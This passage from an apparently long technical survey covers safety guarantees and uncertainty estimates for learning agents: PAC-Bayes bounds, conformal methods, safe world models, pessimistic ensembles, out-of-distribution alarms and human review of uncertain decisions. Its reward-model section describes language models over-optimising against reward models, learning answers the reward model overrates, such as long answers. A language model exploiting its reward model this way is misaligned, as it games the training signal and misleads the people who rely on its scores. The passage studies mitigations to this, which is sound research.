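3. Moving from P to Q adds at most KL(Q ‖ P) to the logarithm of that limit. This step holds for all Q at once, so the designer can choose Q after seeing the data.

The proof does not assume that the true environment or the best network was drawn from P. A poor choice of P makes the KL divergence large and the bound loose, but the bound is still valid.

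The bound can become looser as the network grows. If Q has the same variances as P, moving the mean of one weight by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5 to the KL divergence. Doing this for 10,000 weights adds 5,000. The table assumes 1,000 test episodes without harm and δ = 5%. It includes a tighter version of the bound which, when no harm is observed, equals 1 − exp( −(KL + ln(2√n/δ))/n ).

| KL(Q ‖ P) | Bound above | Tighter version |
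|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 16.9% | 5.6% |
| 500 | 50.4% | 39.8% |
| 5,000 | Above 100% | 99.3% |

For comparison, the zero-failure bound for a single policy fixed in advance is 0.3%. A common way to reduce the KL divergence is to train P on part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. If Q stays close to P, the bound can be informative even for a large network, though the procedure is then much like an ordinary held-out test.

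In reinforcement learning, the bound is often even looser. Transitions from one long run are correlated, and if the correlation takes about 100 steps to fade, 100,000 transitions are worth roughly 1,000 independent ones. Computing the bound also requires R̂(w) for every network that could be drawn from Q. A simulator can run all of these networks on the same test courses, and the guarantee then extends to new courses of the same kind if the simulator is accurate. If the data come from running one policy in the real world, the agent has to reweight episodes, and the large ratios described above can make the bound useless.

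### Guarantees and requirements

The table compares the methods. "Stationary" means the environment, including the people in it, keeps responding to the same actions in the same way.

| Method | What it guarantees | Average or high probability | Data | Safe starting policy | Known action probabilities | Stationary environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction, with any score | The set contains the next outcome | Average; high probability with a higher threshold and independent data | Exchangeable | No | No | Yes |
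| Conformal safety analysis (Ma and colleagues) | A whole trajectory avoids unsafe states | A stated probability per trajectory | Exchangeable trajectories | No, but calibration runs can cause harm | No | Yes |
| Intervals for endless tasks (Gan and colleagues) | The interval contains the return | Average, and only in the limit | Approximately exchangeable after resampling | No | Known or estimated if the policy changes | Yes |
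| Conformal Policy Control (Prinster and colleagues) | Expected loss is at most α plus a stability term | Average | Records from known earlier policies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated safety tests | Every policy used meets the budget | High probability | Fresh independent episodes for each test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PAC-Bayes bound | Limits the expected loss of networks drawn from Q | High probability | Independent episodes | No | Only with data from another policy | Yes |

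## Does Bayesian uncertainty reduce harm in practice without a guarantee?

A designer who cannot meet the requirements for any of these guarantees can still add an uncertainty estimate to an agent and test whether it helps. Agents with these estimates generally do better in experiments, but most of the experiments measure reward or detection rates, and few measure harm. The estimates also fail to warn the agent when every network makes the same mistake, because the networks' predictions then agree.

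### Penalising two kinds of risk

Depeweg and colleagues used their split of the variance to choose policies as well as to describe predictions. For each time step t of a simulated run, let mₜ(w) be the expected cost under the network with weights w, and vₜ(w) the variance of that cost. The policy minimises

expected total cost + Σₜ √( b² Var[ mₜ(w) ] + g² E[ vₜ(w) ] )

where b sets the penalty on epistemic uncertainty and g the penalty on noise. If the epistemic variance at one step is 0.09 and the aleatoric variance is 0.16, the penalty is 0.6 with b = 2 and g = 0, and 0.8 with b = 0 and g = 2.

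The epistemic term is justified because, if the real system's weights were a draw from the posterior, the epistemic variance would equal the expected squared gap between the predicted and the real average cost at that step. Credible sets have correct average coverage under the same condition. The epistemic variance also depends on how the posterior is approximated. In the toy problems, it vanished as the inference method approached ordinary variational inference, and a penalty on it would then have no effect.

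They tested the objective in 2017 on two simulators. The first imitates an industrial plant, and its 30,000 recorded transitions came from a controller that mostly kept two settings between 40 and 60 on a scale of 0 to 100. The second imitates a wind turbine and had about 5,000 recorded transitions. For comparison, they also tested a policy that ignored risk, one that weighted both risks equally, and one that avoided states far from the training data.

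On the plant, the policy trained without regard to risk had high costs, and its real costs diverged from the predicted ones after about 20 steps. Penalising only epistemic uncertainty gave the best trade-off between low cost and accurate prediction, and adding a penalty on noise worsened performance. On the turbine, the best policies had a heavy penalty on noise. The best weights therefore depended on the system, and Depeweg and colleagues could compare them only because they could run every policy on the simulator that stood in for reality. They do not state how many times they repeated the policy training.

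An earlier version, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017), calls a policy safe if its average performance stays close to what the model predicted. That definition alone would count a policy as safe if it caused exactly as much damage as the model predicted.

### Safe world models

Newer agents measure cost directly. Latyshev and colleagues compared their agent, SPOWL, with TD-MPC2, a similar planner that ignores safety, and SafeDreamer, which aims for almost no violations. The table gives results for three of their seven simulated tasks after 5 million steps. The last column multiplies their average cost per step by the number of steps.

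| Task | Agent | Reward | Final cost per episode | Total cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reaching goals | SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 | 66,500 |
| | SafeDreamer | 12.0 | 10.3 | 80,000 |
| | TD-MPC2 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 257,500 |
| Simple robot, pressing buttons | SPOWL | 10.0 | 5.4 | 134,500 |
| | SafeDreamer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 79,500 |
| | TD-MPC2 | 33.4 | 103.3 | 609,500 |
| Four-legged robot, reaching goals | SPOWL | 38.9 | 2.0 | 137,500 |
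| | SafeDreamer | 0.2 | 0 | 109,000 |
| | TD-MPC2 | 61.0 | 70.9 | 341,000 |

SPOWL's final policies cause far less harm than TD-MPC2's, and on the first task they earn almost as much reward. But the agent incurred tens of thousands of units of safety cost during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but could be disastrous on a real robot. Latyshev and colleagues name violations early in training as the main unsolved safety problem.

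The table also does not isolate the effect of uncertainty, because SPOWL differs from TD-MPC2 in its constrained training and safety thresholds as well. In a separate comparison that comes closer to isolating it, agents with a single network for predicting long-term cost did worse than agents with five, and ensembles larger than five brought no significant improvement. Training the policy on the highest of the predictions was safer overall than training it on their average, but on two tasks it lowered reward without improving safety.

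All of SPOWL's cost networks receive their input from one encoder, a network that compresses the robot's observations. If the encoder discards the information that distinguishes a hazard from open floor, none of the cost networks can recover it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes a similar failure. A robot's internal state no longer represents a hidden obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it. The survey concludes that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety, because a small error can pass through planning and control before it does damage.

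### Pessimism on fixed data

Many agents that learn from recorded data make their value estimates pessimistic by subtracting a multiple of the spread among several value networks. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed in *Why So Pessimistic?* that this fails if the agent trains every network on the same pessimistic target, computed from the whole ensemble, as many agents do. They proved that for very wide networks, the resulting penalty can turn into a bonus.

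Suppose a network generalises in such a way that its value at input x falls by 0.5 whenever its target at input y rises by 1. The networks' own disagreement has a standard deviation of 1 at x and 4 at y. If the networks share pessimistic targets, the target at y drops by 4, which raises the value at x by 2. The penalty at x is only 1, so the "pessimistic" value there ends up 1 too high. If each network instead uses its own targets, the agent subtracts a standard deviation only once, at the end. When the disagreements at x and y are independent, it subtracts √(1 + 0.25 × 16), or about 2.2. This penalty never becomes a bonus, because a standard deviation cannot be negative. Shared targets produced a bonus somewhere in 221 of 1,000 randomly generated small problems.

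The MSG agent trains each network on its own targets. In the hardest tests, a four-legged robot had to reach the far corner of a maze. The agent had to learn this from recordings of aimless runs, with a reward only at the goal. IQL and CQL are earlier methods that keep the agent close to the recorded data.

| Maze and dataset | MSG, 64 networks | MSG, 4 networks | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
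| Medium, play | 89.6 | 83.0 | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 88.6 | 83.0 | 70.0 | 53.7 |
| Large, play | 72.6 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 15.8 |
| Large, diverse | 71.4 | 58.2 | 47.5 | 14.9 |

With shared targets, the agent failed these mazes completely at both ensemble sizes, although its program differed from the independent-target version by only two lines. This is strong evidence for independent training. The reported scores are somewhat inflated, because Ghasemipour and colleagues ran eight settings five times each and reported the best. If all eight were equally good and single runs varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best average would be about 6 points too high. Someone with only recorded data and a real robot could not pick the best setting this way without running the bad ones on the robot.

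The number of networks an agent needs depends on the task. On simple running tasks, going from 4 networks to 64 made no noticeable difference. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) also reports that two networks did about as well as four on two datasets of a running cheetah. However, *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) found that SAC-N, an agent that uses only the lowest value estimate in its ensemble, needed 200 to 500 networks to control a hopping robot. A variant that increases disagreement among the networks needed fewer than 50.

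So many networks are needed partly because the minimum of their estimates is used. *UNIQ* (2026) gives the expected minimum of N Gaussian estimates as the mean minus c(N) standard deviations, where c(N) grows very slowly, from about 1.5 for 10 networks to 3.0 for 500. An agent with 10 networks can get the same average pessimism as the minimum of 500 by subtracting 3 standard deviations from the mean, though its estimate of the standard deviation will be noisier. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this approach when training its value networks, with separately tuned penalties for familiar and unfamiliar actions.

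An ensemble of sixty-four separate networks trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single network. A shared network with sixty-four outputs kept 88% of the single network's speed, but such designs failed in the mazes under most settings. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists computation as the drawback of plain ensembles.

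Adding more networks to the ensemble also cannot make up for narrow data. If the recordings come only from an expert, no network has been trained on the results of bad actions. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that on expert recordings of the hopping robot, the ensemble became overconfident and its uncertainty estimates generalised poorly outside the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found they needed an extra penalty on unrecorded actions in such cases. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that predicted uncertainty may not match the true dynamics far from the data. Its method keeps a range of policies with different degrees of caution instead of fixing one penalty.

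In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), the agent's estimate of its own return stayed below the true return throughout training, as a cautious user would want. The agent's values also dropped wherever its models disagreed, but the algorithm is designed to lower them there, so this confirms that the penalty works as designed and is little evidence that the avoided actions were bad. All of these benchmarks measure return, and none counts accidents. They show that pessimism prevents the overestimates that lead to poor policies, which probably reduces accidents too.

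### Recognising unfamiliar states

An agent that hands over control needs to detect when its situation differs from those it was trained on. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether uncertainty about action values can be used to detect this. They trained agents on one layout of a two-room grid and one range of landing sites for a simulated rocket, then moved the starting points and goals further and further away. They flagged a state as out-of-distribution when its uncertainty exceeded the average on the training data by more than one standard deviation.

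The alarm's F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of unfamiliar states that set it off). On the grid, ensembles of ten outputs on a shared network scored from 0.674 for the smallest change to 0.958 for a large one. Dropout with learned rates scored between 0.020 and 0.738 on the grid and between 0.280 and 0.484 on the rocket task, where the best ensemble reached 0.903. At one point the dropout agent's uncertainty fell sharply as the layout moved further from training, even though its return was also falling. These results are averages over 30 evaluation episodes.

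An F1 score does not determine how many unfamiliar states the alarm misses. At 0.674, the alarm could miss anywhere from none of them, if about half its alarms are false, to 49%, if none are false. At 0.958, it misses at most 8%. The lower score may also understate the ensemble's performance, because Sedlmeier and colleagues counted every state in a changed layout as unfamiliar, although for the smallest change, 64% of the combinations of start and goal columns had also occurred in training.

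False alarms are a bigger problem in use than in the test. If uncertainties on familiar states are roughly Gaussian, about 16% of them exceed the threshold and trigger false alarms. If one state in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the alarm catches 90% of those, only about one alarm in 180 is genuine, and an operator would soon stop responding. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

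An unfamiliar state is not always more dangerous than a familiar one. If a car has crossed the same icy bridge a thousand times, its model may have little uncertainty about the crossing, even if the bridge still causes a skid once in 5,000 crossings.

### Reward models for language models

Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Past a certain point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, because the language model has learned to produce answers that the reward model overrates. This is called over-optimisation, and it is another case of a search finding the errors in an estimate.

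Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of reward models and used a much larger reward model in place of human judges. When they picked the best of many answers by a pessimistic score, over-optimisation practically disappeared and performance improved by up to 70%. When they trained the language model with reinforcement learning, the ensemble always reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, used a Laplace approximation instead of an ensemble and also reduced over-optimisation when picking the best of many answers.

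Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Helping or Herding?* Ensembles outperformed single reward models and worked better when their members differed from the first stage of training, not just the last. But some kinds of exploitation persisted because all the members made similar errors.

When reward models share an error, the spread of their scores can understate the error of their average. Suppose that each of five reward models has an error with variance 1, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8. The variance among the five scores is then only 0.2 on average, a standard deviation of 0.45. The error of their average has a variance of 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84, a standard deviation of 0.92, which is about twice as large. Even with a thousand models, that variance would be about 0.8. Shared errors can come from the training data. If human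 judges tend to prefer long answers, every reward model trained on their choices can learn that preference, and a larger or newer model trained on the same comparisons would learn it too.

### Is relative uncertainty enough?

Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, list safety among the benefits of Bayesian uncertainty for agents. This view is defensible without any claim about coverage, because an agent needs only the order of its uncertainties to rank decisions by risk. That order stays the same even if every standard deviation is three times too small.

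Suppose a fleet of delivery robots makes 1,000 difficult decisions a day, 20 of which would cause damage, and a human operator has time to review 100. Reviewing 100 at random would catch two of the 20 on average. If 15 of the 20 are among the 100 most uncertain decisions, reviewing those instead would catch 15. This is worthwhile even without a theorem, and the company can check the benefit by counting damaged parcels. The results for ensembles in this section, like the race-car experiments described earlier, suggest that such gains are realistic.

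The opposing worry is that people will use the uncertainty estimate to justify less oversight. Suppose the fleet's operators had been watching every decision and catching 18 of the 20 dangerous ones. If the company adds the uncertainty ranking and keeps the operators, damage can only fall, provided they stay as attentive. If it uses the ranking to justify reviewing only 100 decisions, the number of damaging decisions rises from two a day to five. The estimate is equally accurate in both cases. A display that reads "99% safe" makes cutting review more tempting than one that only sorts the decisions, because the figure looks like a measured failure rate.

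Ordinary tests do little to correct that impression, because a few dozen episodes will usually miss a rare accident, even one severe enough to exceed the safety budget. Researchers also choose the test tasks in advance, often while tuning the method on them, so the tasks may not include the conditions that cause the accident.

Both sides can be right about the same system. The ranking argument is convincing where mistakes are frequent enough to count and the people in charge keep their other safeguards. It is much weaker for rare disasters, because until some have happened, the company cannot check whether the ranking puts them near the top. A hazard that no network has learned to recognise would be near the bottom of the list, among the decisions nobody reviews.
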